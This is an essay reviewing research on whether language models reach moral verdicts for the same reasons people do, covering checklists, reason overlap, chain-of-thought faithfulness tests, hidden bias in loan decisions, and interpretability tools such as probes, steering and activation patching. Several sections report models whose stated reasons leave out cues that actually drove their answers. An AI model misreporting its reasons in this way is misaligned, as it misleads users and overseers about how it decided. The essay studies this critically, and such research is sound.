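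Two later studies are more favourable to models. The first uses MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed 10 to 30 points that a good analysis should cover. The best models' analyses covered only about 60% to 70% of these points, weighted by importance. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this comparison was unfair because the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote essays. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, these covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points.

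So models can identify many more relevant considerations than they mention in an ordinary answer. But four much smaller models did almost as well, covering 81.2% to 86.2%. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, covered 81.2% with its checklist but only 54.4% with its essays. Perhaps even small models have broad moral knowledge, as Zhu and Lazar conclude. Alternatively, a long checklist of general points, such as who might get hurt and whether anyone has made a promise, may cover much of what a philosopher would write about almost any dilemma. Scoring each checklist against the philosophers' points for a different dilemma would show how much of its coverage comes from general points.

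The second study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), tested whether irrelevant material distracts models from the morally relevant features of a case. It used 1,000 computer-written cases and eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model listed these features for the case alone, and again with an unrelated short story, extra details or someone's old chat history added.

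To compare the lists, the researchers used another model to turn each feature into numbers representing its meaning, matched each feature with the most similar one in the other list, and averaged the similarities. The highest possible score is 1. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, while lists for the same case with and without distractions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed but apparently had little effect on their content. A far smaller model, with half a billion parameters, often scored no higher than the level for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect a serious failure.

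Average similarity could still miss a small but important change. Suppose a model lists ten features for the original case, and only one of them should decide the verdict. When distractions are added, the model drops that feature. If the other nine have similarities of 0.90 and the dropped one has a best match of 0.60, the average is 0.87, higher than any of the eight models' averages. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model that gave the same generic list for every case would look perfectly stable, so stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but doesn't prove it.

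Lazar, who worked on both of these studies, writes that moral sensitivity in short written cases "basically seems solved", though he says the test may not be discriminating enough. He also thinks that whoever reduces a real situation to a few hundred words has already made most of the decisions about what matters.

Even a perfect list of relevant features wouldn't show that a model's verdict depends on them, and neither would the reasons the model gives to defend its verdict. The short stories in the distraction test came from Shaw and colleagues' earlier study of models' moral judgments. According to Zhu and Lazar, that study found that irrelevant emotional material could shift judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The two studies' results may differ only because they used different models and cases. But an unrelated story might also change a model's verdict while leaving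 its list of relevant features almost the same. To find out, researchers would have to collect both a list and a verdict from the same model on the same cases, then remove the listed features one at a time and see whether the verdict changes.

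## The reasons people and models give for the same moral verdict

The simplest way to find out whether a person and a model reach a moral verdict for the same reasons is to ask them both. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, using 500 short items from an existing collection of moral questions. Seven models and three people from a pool of five judged each item. For 300 of the items, the people and models also chose their reasons from the same fixed list.

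The three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority human verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. The people agreed with one another on 88.1%, though matching a majority is easier than matching an individual. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the models judge much as people do.

### An excuse at the toll booth

In 100 of the items, someone gives an excuse for not doing a duty. People and models first decided whether the excuse was reasonable, then chose one of four descriptions: impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. People chose "irrelevant" most often, 37.9% of the time. The three frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time, and the four open models 55.8%.

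One item pairs the question "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" with the reply "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant and every model called it morally wrong. Machidon and colleagues conclude that the models were judging the theft itself, while the people were judging whether it was relevant to the toll.

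But both descriptions are true, and the form allowed only one. Another item makes the explanation about theft less convincing. Someone who is soon supposed to walk the dog refuses because they walked him yesterday. Having walked a dog yesterday isn't wrong, but several models that rejected this excuse also labeled it morally wrong. They may have applied the label to skipping the walk. If so, some of the gap between people and models comes from how they interpreted the form.

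A better test would be an excuse that mentions a wrong but still works. Suppose someone is asked, "Aren't you supposed to be at work tomorrow?" and replies, "No, they fired me for stealing." The stealing was wrong, but someone who has lost a job has no duty to turn up for it. A person who judges excuses by their relevance will accept this one, while a model that judges them by whether they mention wrongdoing will reject it.

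### How much people's own reasons overlap

People who agree on a verdict often give different reasons too, so there is a human ceiling for reasons as well as for verdicts. For some items, people and models could choose several of ten moral principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of choices, A and B, as

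overlap = (number of principles in both A and B) / (number in A or B or both)

If one person chooses harm and truthfulness and another chooses harm and respect, they share one principle out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. The first two rows of the table show this overlap, and the other two show how often both sides chose the same single reason.

| Reasons compared | Two people | Person and model | Two frontier models |
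|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles behind excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Description of the excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Reason for a verdict about fairness | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

An overlap of 0.35 between people and models is not strong evidence that they have different reasons, because people overlap with one another by only 0.42. In all four rows, the overlap between people and models is at least 83% of the overlap among people. Most of the mismatch is therefore the kind of disagreement about which reason to pick that people also have with one another.

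The rest of the difference is harder to dismiss, because a model that always picked the most typical human reasons could have exceeded the human ceiling, but these models fell below it. The models also differed from people in similar ways. On everyday wrongs, people and models both cited harm most often, but the frontier models cited respect more than people did (25.7% of choices against 18.4%), and people more often cited promises and truthfulness. There were only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background, so it is hard to know whether other people would choose similar reasons. The percentages also include items on which the verdicts differed, so they don't show how often people and models reached the same verdict for different reasons.

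Agreement on verdicts was a poor guide to agreement on reasons, even when comparing models. Claude and Gemini agreed with people's verdicts at almost the same rate, 88.9% and 88.7%, but Gemini's choice of reasons was considerably further from people's than Claude's was.

Machidon and colleagues describe the models' moral vocabulary as narrower than people's. Zhu and Lazar, however, compared checklists of considerations that models wrote for moral dilemmas with philosophers' lists. They used 100 dilemmas chosen because the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most points that the models had missed. Even on these, points found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one. A model may favour a few reasons when it has to choose from a fixed set and still be able to produce many more.

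### What motivated the whistleblower

Judging someone's character usually involves forming a view of their motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story in which a doctor learns that a colleague is billing a health insurer for treatment he never gave. Depending on the version, the doctor stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Participants in an earlier study had rated the doctor's character and four possible motives on a six-point scale. Five models did the same, each simulating 200 people per version.

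The table shows how much the average ratings rose when the doctor reported the fraud in any of the three ways instead of staying silent. The human figures come from 125 people.

| Rating | People | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 | +1.12 | +2.21 | +2.27 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 | +1.74 | +4.95 | +3.62 | +3.93 |
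| Helping others | −0.01 | +0.65 | +1.74 | +2.15 | +2.60 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.31 | −1.06 | −2.76 | −0.73 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | +0.26 | −0.20 | +0.49 | −0.15 | −0.38 |

People and models both rated a doctor who reported the fraud more favourably and as having a stronger sense of duty. But people did not rate the whistleblower as any more motivated to help others, and they attributed more hostility towards the colleague. Every model rated the wish to help higher. The smallest of these increases, 0.65, is above the 95% interval for the change in human ratings, which runs from −0.50 to 0.48.

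These differences barely show in the correlations. For character, the models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95 in this sample, but each correlation uses only four pairs of numbers, one per version of the story. With four pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.95 to be unlikely to arise by chance. It can also be high when a model's ratings miss an important contrast. Suppose people's average ratings for silence, hospital, regulator and newspaper are 3, 5, 5 and 4, and a model's are 4, 5, 5 and 4. The correlation is 0.90, although the model rates staying silent and going to the newspaper the same. Llama likewise gave nearly equal ratings to the silent doctor (4.09) and the one who went to the newspaper (4.08), yet its ratings correlated with people's at 0.92.

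People and models also differed in how strongly their hostility ratings were linked to their character ratings. Among people, each extra point of hostility went with a character rating about 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, after controlling for the other motives and the version of the story. The link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. This may partly reflect how the models used the scale, since their ratings bunched near the top. In two versions of the story, Gemini gave the same duty rating every time.

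A rater might decide that the doctor is a good person and then fill in flattering motives to match, so none of this shows that anybody based their judgment of the doctor's character on a motive. Researchers could test this by stating the motive in the story. If the story says that the doctor reports the fraud to get the colleague's job, and a model's character rating stays the same, the motives it listed probably weren't its reason for the rating.

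### Agreeing on responsibility and ignoring it

A judgment that people and models share may still not affect the final decision. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models stories about two patients who both need the only available kidney. One patient has a habit, such as heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. On a five-point scale, the models rated that patient's responsibility for the habit at 4.43 on average, and people in an earlier study had rated it at 4.42.

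Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient. The models mostly chose to decide at random, and rated it unfair to allocate a kidney based on behaviour. Seven of the models also did the task with extended reasoning. This generally raised their ratings of responsibility but did not bring their allocations closer to people's.

Some people share the models' view that a drinker has an equal claim to a kidney, so this is a moral disagreement and not necessarily a mistake. If Hosseini and colleagues had asked only about responsibility, people and models would have looked identical, so a matching list of considerations is weak evidence that they reason the same way.

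### Reasons before and after a decision

All these studies compare what people and models say about their verdicts. A stated reason is evidence about the reason that produced the verdict only if it is faithful. One sign that it may not be faithful is that it changes depending on when the researcher asks for it.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. The models reasoned before deciding in one condition and explained their decisions afterwards in the other. Another model sorted their reasons into those about outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, and those about duties and rights, such as treating everyone equally. The share of reasons about outcomes exceeded the share about duties and rights by 0.05 when models reasoned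 first and by 0.23 when they explained afterwards.

In dilemmas with groups of different sizes, models saved the larger group less often when they explained their choices afterwards (a score of 0.64) than when they reasoned first (0.79), even though they talked more about outcomes in the later explanations. The kinds of reasons a model gave beforehand also predicted its choices better than the kinds it gave afterwards. Samway and colleagues suggest that explanations written afterwards may justify a decision the model made on some other basis.

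However, the two conditions produced different decisions, so they can't be used to compare two explanations of the same decision. Cai and colleagues found a similar problem in their survey about affordable housing. When they asked three models for a brief explanation before the answer, between 20.6% and 35.3% of answers differed from those the models gave without explaining. Some of those answers would have changed anyway because the models' answers were partly random. But asking a model to reason first may change the decision a researcher is trying to study.

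### Written reasoning that leaves out a cue

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this text is faithful, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint was one of the reasons for its answer, and faithful reasoning should include it.

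*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. An earlier study with the same kinds of hint had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. By a keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time, so a user who reads only the final answer would learn much less.

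These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For one kind of hint, agreement between classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a hint only when it checks its answer at the end, even though the hint had no effect on that answer. It also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the hint is a professor's opinion, which leads a model to think of three arguments for answer B, and those arguments then lead it to choose B. The written arguments did produce the answer, but the text leaves out why the model thought of those arguments and not others.

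*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates these questions. Written reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, necessary if changing it changes the answer, and complete if it contains everything in the question that affected the answer. In the example, the reasoning could be sufficient and necessary but incomplete. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how to find where a hint acts by stopping the reasoning at different points, having the model continue many times from each one, and seeing how the answers change. A hint might distort one early step, or it might bias each step slightly so that no single sentence looks wrong.

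Ordinary details, like planted hints, can affect a model's decision without being mentioned in its reasons. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on loans, job interviews and university places, then changed one detail at a time. In 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical ones. In one pair, it rejected one applicant because of their debt but approved the other, reasoning that good credit outweighed the same level of debt. When changing the religion changed the decision, only 12.4% of the responses gave religion as a reason.

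That last figure probably makes the reasoning look less faithful than it was. A difference of 3.7 points across 2,500 pairs is about 92 applications. Suppose 192 decisions changed in favour of the minority applicant and 100 changed the other way. Then about 200 of the 292 changes could be close cases that any small edit might have tipped, and in those the model would have been right not to mention religion. The overall difference is still good evidence that religion affected some decisions, but it can't show which ones.

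### Checking a stated reason against many choices

Given enough of a model's decisions, researchers can estimate which factors its choices depend on and compare them with the reasons it gives. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four small models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option was low, medium or high on each of four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. For each choice, the model also said which attribute had mattered most.

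For each model and topic, the researchers then fitted the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

where p is the probability of choosing option A, d_f is how many steps better A is than B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight of that attribute. The attribute with the largest β_f × d_f in favour of the predicted choice is the inferred driver. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.0 and safety 0.6. If drug A is one step better on efficacy and two steps better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.0 and safety 1.2. Safety is then the driver of this choice, although efficacy matters more in general.

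The formula predicted 80.4% of new choices, so the models were not choosing arbitrarily. But the attribute a model named matched the one inferred to have contributed most to its choice only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches involved near-ties, like the one between efficacy and safety. The mismatch rate was 42% when the gap between the two largest contributions was smallest and 11% when it was largest.

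The formula could also be wrong about the reason for a choice, so Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the stated and inferred reasons differed, removed attributes from the descriptions, and asked the models again. Removing the inferred reason changed the choice 59.2% of the time, and removing the stated reason changed it 36.0% of the time. Some choices would have changed anyway, because the models were inconsistent when the researchers repeated or reordered a problem. Still, the formula was a better guide to what the choice depended on than the model's own report.

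This test is stronger than judging how impressive an explanation sounds. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sorted more than 600 answers from 13 models into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. It placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people. It also reports that some models justified their choices with high-minded principles but chose actions that fit lower stages better. The paper suggests that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself.

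The evidence about the models' language is good, although other AI models scored it, but the evidence about their reasoning is weaker. Kohlberg assigned stages by how people justified a choice, and two people at the same stage could choose opposite actions. Calling an action "low-stage" therefore requires an extra assumption about which choices go with which principles. Kasat and colleagues also found that reasons and actions were fairly consistent overall. They would have had to vary whether a principle applied to find out whether it affects a choice.

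### How well people report their own reasons

People's explanations are not a perfectly faithful standard either. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes the stockings experiment, in which shoppers favoured the rightmost pair without mentioning its position. They argued that people often explain their behaviour using a general theory of what would plausibly cause it. As evidence, they reported that people who only heard a description of an experiment often gave the same explanations as those who had taken part. The later study by Morris and colleagues, on how people choose homes and films, is more encouraging.

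The best-known evidence on moral judgments comes from Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, who described "moral dumbfounding" in 2000. They told students about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong and mentioned risks such as birth defects or emotional harm. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many dropped the reason but kept the verdict. Some said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong.

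The interviewer was in effect removing a stated reason to see whether the verdict changed, as Freedman and Toni later did with models. But the test works only if the listener accepts that the reason is gone. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, found that many people didn't believe the story's assurance that nobody would come to harm, so expected harm could have been their real reason all along. Very few people counted as dumbfounded once the researchers took this into account. McHugh and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding*, still found some people who kept their verdict while admitting they had no reason for it. So the effect seems to exist, but the original interviews probably exaggerated it.

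Both people and models may misreport their reasons for a moral verdict. The people who called the toll-booth excuse irrelevant may have recoiled from the theft first and thought of the more precise objection afterwards. A model that called the excuse morally wrong may have rejected it because it had nothing to do with the toll. Nobody has yet given people and models the same moral cases, collected reasons from both, and then removed those reasons from the cases one at a time, so we can't say whether people or models report their moral reasons more faithfully. Researchers can also compare a model's explanation with its internal activity, which they can't record in comparable detail in a person.

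### Right acts done for the wrong reason

A model that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason may go wrong in other cases. Philosophers have long asked whether a right act done for the wrong reason is flawed in any other way. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant says that the shopkeeper acts as duty requires, but that his honesty has no moral worth because he doesn't act from duty.

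Many people would give less credit to a shopkeeper who charges a child a fair price only because cheating wouldn't pay than to one who does it because his customers deserve fair prices. One explanation is that the first shopkeeper is unreliable, since he would cheat the child if it paid. But many people would still give him less credit if he lived in a town where cheats always get caught, so that cheating would never pay. If they are right, moral worth involves more than reliability.

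Philosophers disagree about what gives an act moral worth. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Huck isn't acting from duty as he understands it, so on Kant's view he seems to deserve no credit. Arpaly thinks he does, because he is responding to the fact that Jim is a person, which makes helping him right. Julia Markovits defends a related view in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), that an act has moral worth if the agent's reasons for doing it are the reasons that make it right. She doesn't require that the agent would also have acted well in other circumstances, so someone who pulls a stranger from a burning car for the stranger's sake deserves credit even if a slightly hotter fire would have scared them off.

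Paulina Sliwa objects in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016) that an agent must also know that the act is right. On her view, Huck deserves full credit only if he knows at some level that he should help Jim.

All these theories are about when an agent deserves credit. If a model has no motives and cares about nothing, it deserves no credit for a right verdict, whichever cue produced it, just as a calculator deserves none for a correct sum. Moral worth then can't distinguish a model that responds to the suffering in a story from one that responds to the word "stealing", because neither has any. The debate between Arpaly and Sliwa about what Huck must know doesn't arise for such a model either. Whether current models have anything like motives is a separate dispute.

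Markovits's comparison still applies in a reduced form. Researchers can ask whether the considerations that an output depends on are the ones that justify it, without assuming that the model cares about them. This is close to what Haas and colleagues mean by moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which gives three purposes for assessing it: predicting what a model will do, deciding how far the public should trust the model, and justifying moral attributions to it. Only the third depends on whether the model can deserve credit. Prediction depends mostly on what the model would do in other circumstances, which Markovits sets aside when judging a person's act.

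Operative reasons also matter for the people a decision affects. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan partly because of the applicant's religion but gives debt as the reason. The refusal might even be correct, because the applicant does owe too much. But the applicant has a false account of how the bank decided, and can't object to the use of religion without knowing about it. That would wrong the applicant even if the model had no motives and never made a bad loan.

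## Looking inside models for the features they use

A bank that wanted to know whether religion had affected a loan decision could look inside its model instead of asking the model for a reason. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can map which parts of an input most affected the output, check what information the activity contains, or change the activity and see whether the output changes. Only the third method directly tests whether the activity helps produce the answer, but the first two often help researchers choose what to change.

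### Attribution maps

An *attribution map* marks the regions of an input that most affected the output. For a photograph, it looks like a heat map laid over the picture. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method that starts with a classifier's score for a label, such as "horse", and works backwards through the calculation until every pixel has a share of the score. The shares add up to the whole:

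Σ R_p = f(x)

Here f(x) is the score for image x, and R_p is pixel p's share of that score. If the score is 10 and the shares of the pixels in one corner add up to 7, the map attributes most of the score to that corner.

Two classifiers both did very well on test photographs from a standard collection. One was a neural network, and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. On some horse photographs, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The collection contained 9,963 images, and people rarely look through that many.

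To test whether the older classifier used the tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues cut it out of horse photographs. The classifier's score for "horse" fell significantly, while the neural network's score hardly changed. When they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

Most of the horse photographs had no tag, so the classifier must also have used other cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the classifier's maps by similarity and found that it sometimes relied on the horse and rider, and sometimes on hurdles and other surroundings. A classifier can therefore give different photographs the same label for different reasons.

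Sorting the maps also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when looking at them one by one. The network needed square images, so its input included artificial borders, which were mostly plain blue in aeroplane photographs. The network had learned to use these borders as a cue for "aeroplane", and changing how they were filled strongly affected its output.

A map shows where a cue is, but not what it is. If a map highlights a horse's flank, the classifier could be using the texture of the coat, its colour or the outline of the belly.

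### Similar predictions with different maps

Maps are harder to interpret when there is no obvious tag to cut out. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) tested whether maps could show what makes computer-generated pictures look real to people. They used 1,367 pictures that 25 people had rated for authenticity and quality. They attached a small add-on to each of six existing vision networks and trained ten versions of each add-on to predict the average authenticity rating from the network's features.

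The predictions' correlations with people's authenticity ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. Because the ratings were noisy, even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.82. But people's authenticity and quality ratings correlated at 0.84, so a network could have done well just by detecting blur and other flaws. The table shows four of the networks.

| Network | Correlation with authenticity | Correlation with quality | Correlation with authenticity after controlling for quality |
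|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

If VGG16 had tracked only quality, its predictions would still have correlated with authenticity at about 0.84 × 0.61 = 0.51, close to the actual 0.54. The same calculation for EfficientNetB3 gives 0.39, well below its actual 0.50. So EfficientNetB3 had picked up something specific to authenticity, although VGG16 agreed slightly better with people's ratings.

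Re Depaolini and Hasson then used three methods to make attribution maps. Versions of the same network usually had similar maps, partly because they shared all their features and differed only in the add-on. Maps from different networks agreed much less, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. One method covers small patches of a picture and measures how much the predicted rating drops. With this method, the correlations between different networks' maps were close to zero, except for 0.35 between VGG16 and the similar VGG19.

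Two networks can use the same cue and still produce different maps. Both could respond to waxy-looking skin, for example, one mainly on the cheeks and the other mainly on the forehead. Errors in the mapping methods could also make the maps differ. And even consistent maps aren't necessarily informative. By one method, the maps from VGG16's ten versions had an average correlation of 0.99, although the network was mostly tracking quality. The researchers also had no maps of which parts of the pictures people relied on, so they couldn't compare the networks' maps with people's.

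### What probes can show

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's internal activity. It can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. If the sticker program at the parcel depot also received a description of the contents, a probe might be able to tell from the program's internal activity which parcels contain glass, even though the program's decisions depended only on the stickers.

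Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of information about morality in 14 language models. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Instead of training a probe, they used a simpler calculation with the same purpose. They took the average activity for about 200 scenarios involving one concern, such as care, and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios:

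v = (average activity for care) − (average activity for the contrast)

A model's activity is a long list of numbers, so v is a direction in the space of possible lists. Suppose the list had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) for the care texts and (1, 1) for the contrast texts. Then v would be the difference, (2, 0), and only the first number would affect the score. A new text scores high for care if its activity lies far along v.

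Yu and colleagues scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. Seven of the models had learned only to predict text, with no later training as assistants. In all seven, the scores for each of the five concerns separated posts with that label from the comparison posts.

The separation was often slight, though. In the weakest cases, a labelled post would outscore a comparison post only a little more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. In the strongest case, it would do so roughly 69% of the time. Yu and colleagues also reported results from the layer of each model where the separation was greatest, so the results look better than those from a typical layer would.

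These results are evidence that models pick up some information about moral concerns just from predicting text. The information could be shallow, because posts about care may contain words like "hurt" more often than other posts. The results also don't show that a model uses the information when it judges whether an act is wrong.

### From information to influence

To test whether these directions could affect answers, Yu and colleagues added them to the models' activity while the models answered a moral questionnaire. Researchers call this *steering*:

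new activity = old activity + α × v

For example, a positive α pushes the activity towards care, and a negative α pushes it away. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the models' answers rose and fell roughly in proportion to α.

A model can contain information that has little influence on it. Before its training as an assistant, Mistral 7B contained information that separated all five concerns, but the measured effect of steering was only 0.13, compared with 2.62 after that training. Some of this difference could be because a model trained only to predict text is worse at answering questionnaires.

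Steering shows that a direction can change a model's answers, but not that it normally does. To find out whether a model's verdict on a cruel act normally depends on the care direction, researchers would need to remove that direction from the model's activity while it judged the act and see whether the verdict changed.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* uses activity that the model produces naturally. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes to match. They can measure the effect as

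share transferred = (p_patched − p_original) / (p_other − p_original)

where p is the probability of the answer that belongs to the other input. Suppose a model is completing a sentence about the capital of the state that contains a certain city. It gives "Sacramento" a probability of 1% when the city is Dallas and 91% when it is Oakland. If copying some activity from the Oakland run into the Dallas run raises the probability to 73%, that activity transfers 0.72 / 0.90 = 80% of the difference.

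In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a variant of this method to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes the Dallas sentence with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers identified features for Texas and, from the Oakland sentence, features for California. When they turned the Texas features down and the California features up during the Dallas sentence, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't explain this, because the word "Dallas" was still in the sentence.

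They also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using both methods at once. Parallel routes like these can make patching misleading, because changing only one may have no effect if the other is enough, as with the government's two reasons for the drinks tax.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

A single artificial neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues use a second network that is trained to imitate part of the model and is easier to interpret. This method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The second network has 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers trace how these features affect one another, then test their conclusions by altering the original model's activity.

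Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel routes to add 36 and 59. One estimated the total at about 92. The other worked out the last digit, using a feature that is active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and that makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together the two routes give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. This explanation was unfaithful, but not necessarily deceptive. The model had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and may have no access to the method it developed for getting sums right. The explanation was also partly correct, since the model did use the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit, but Lindsey and colleagues didn't find it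 carrying the 1.

The two methods could lead to different mistakes. If the model's estimate were off by more than 5, its answer would be too high or too low by ten or more. A child who forgets to carry always gets an answer that is ten too low, and only in sums that need carrying. Sums that don't need carrying, such as 36 + 52, would therefore help tell the two methods apart if the model ever got them wrong.

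Some of the evidence for the last-digit route comes from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so each volume's year is 1959 plus its number. The feature for the last digits 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

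Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. In a simplified version with ten numbers to each turn, a number's position around the staircase would give its last digit, and its height would give its size. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add much as one moves the hand of a clock. On a clock with ten hours, moving the hand nine hours forward from 6 brings it to 5, the last digit of 15. This account may be partly compatible with Lindsey and colleagues' findings, since both involve the last digit and the size of the total.

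### Different mechanisms for the same reason

A child with a pencil, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a model that uses a helix can all add 36 and 59 to get 95, using the same cues, the digits of the two numbers. If someone changed the 9 to an 8, all three should change their answer to 94. They share the same operative reason but use different mechanisms to get from it to the answer. The horse classifier was different because it used a tag that was not part of the horse.

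Shah and colleagues make a similar distinction using the levels of analysis proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr. Two systems can match at the computational level because they solve the same problem, but differ at the algorithmic level because they represent it differently or take different steps. An unfamiliar mechanism inside a model is therefore not enough to show that its reasons differ from people's. A shared mechanism is also not enough to show that the reasons are the same, since two classifiers could process an image in the same way but give more weight to different cues.

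### Steering a model's response to circumstances

Sauter and Schirmer used steering to control how much the circumstances of a moral dilemma affected the choices of a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each dilemma, they subtracted the model's activity on the original version from its activity on a varied version, such as one in which strangers had become family. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to dilemmas where the variation had made the model more willing to break a moral rule.

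The researchers tested the resulting directions on 32 other dilemmas. Adding a direction increased the variation's effect. Subtracting it reduced the effect, and subtracting it strongly enough reversed the effect. At the highest strength tested, steering increased the model's sensitivity to the circumstances more than written instructions to emphasise them did. Steering also lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability and moral judgment by 1 to 3 percentage points.

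The direction for family might represent closeness to the people affected, but it might also be a general push towards breaking rules. The weighted average would include such a push if there was one, and the dilemmas can't distinguish the two explanations because every variation favoured breaking the rule. A better test would be a dilemma in which family is a reason to keep a rule, such as a promise to one's own child. Adding the direction should make the model more likely to keep the promise if the direction represents closeness, and more likely to break it if the direction is a general push towards breaking rules.

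### Comparable evidence about people

Comparing a model with a person also requires knowing what happens in the person's brain. Yu and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which different moral concerns produced overlapping but distinguishable patterns of activity, which resembles their own finding that models separate the five concerns. But a brain scan, like a probe, doesn't show that the person's verdict depends on the concern. Researchers can't test for that dependence by copying one person's thought about family into another person's brain and seeing whether the verdict changes.

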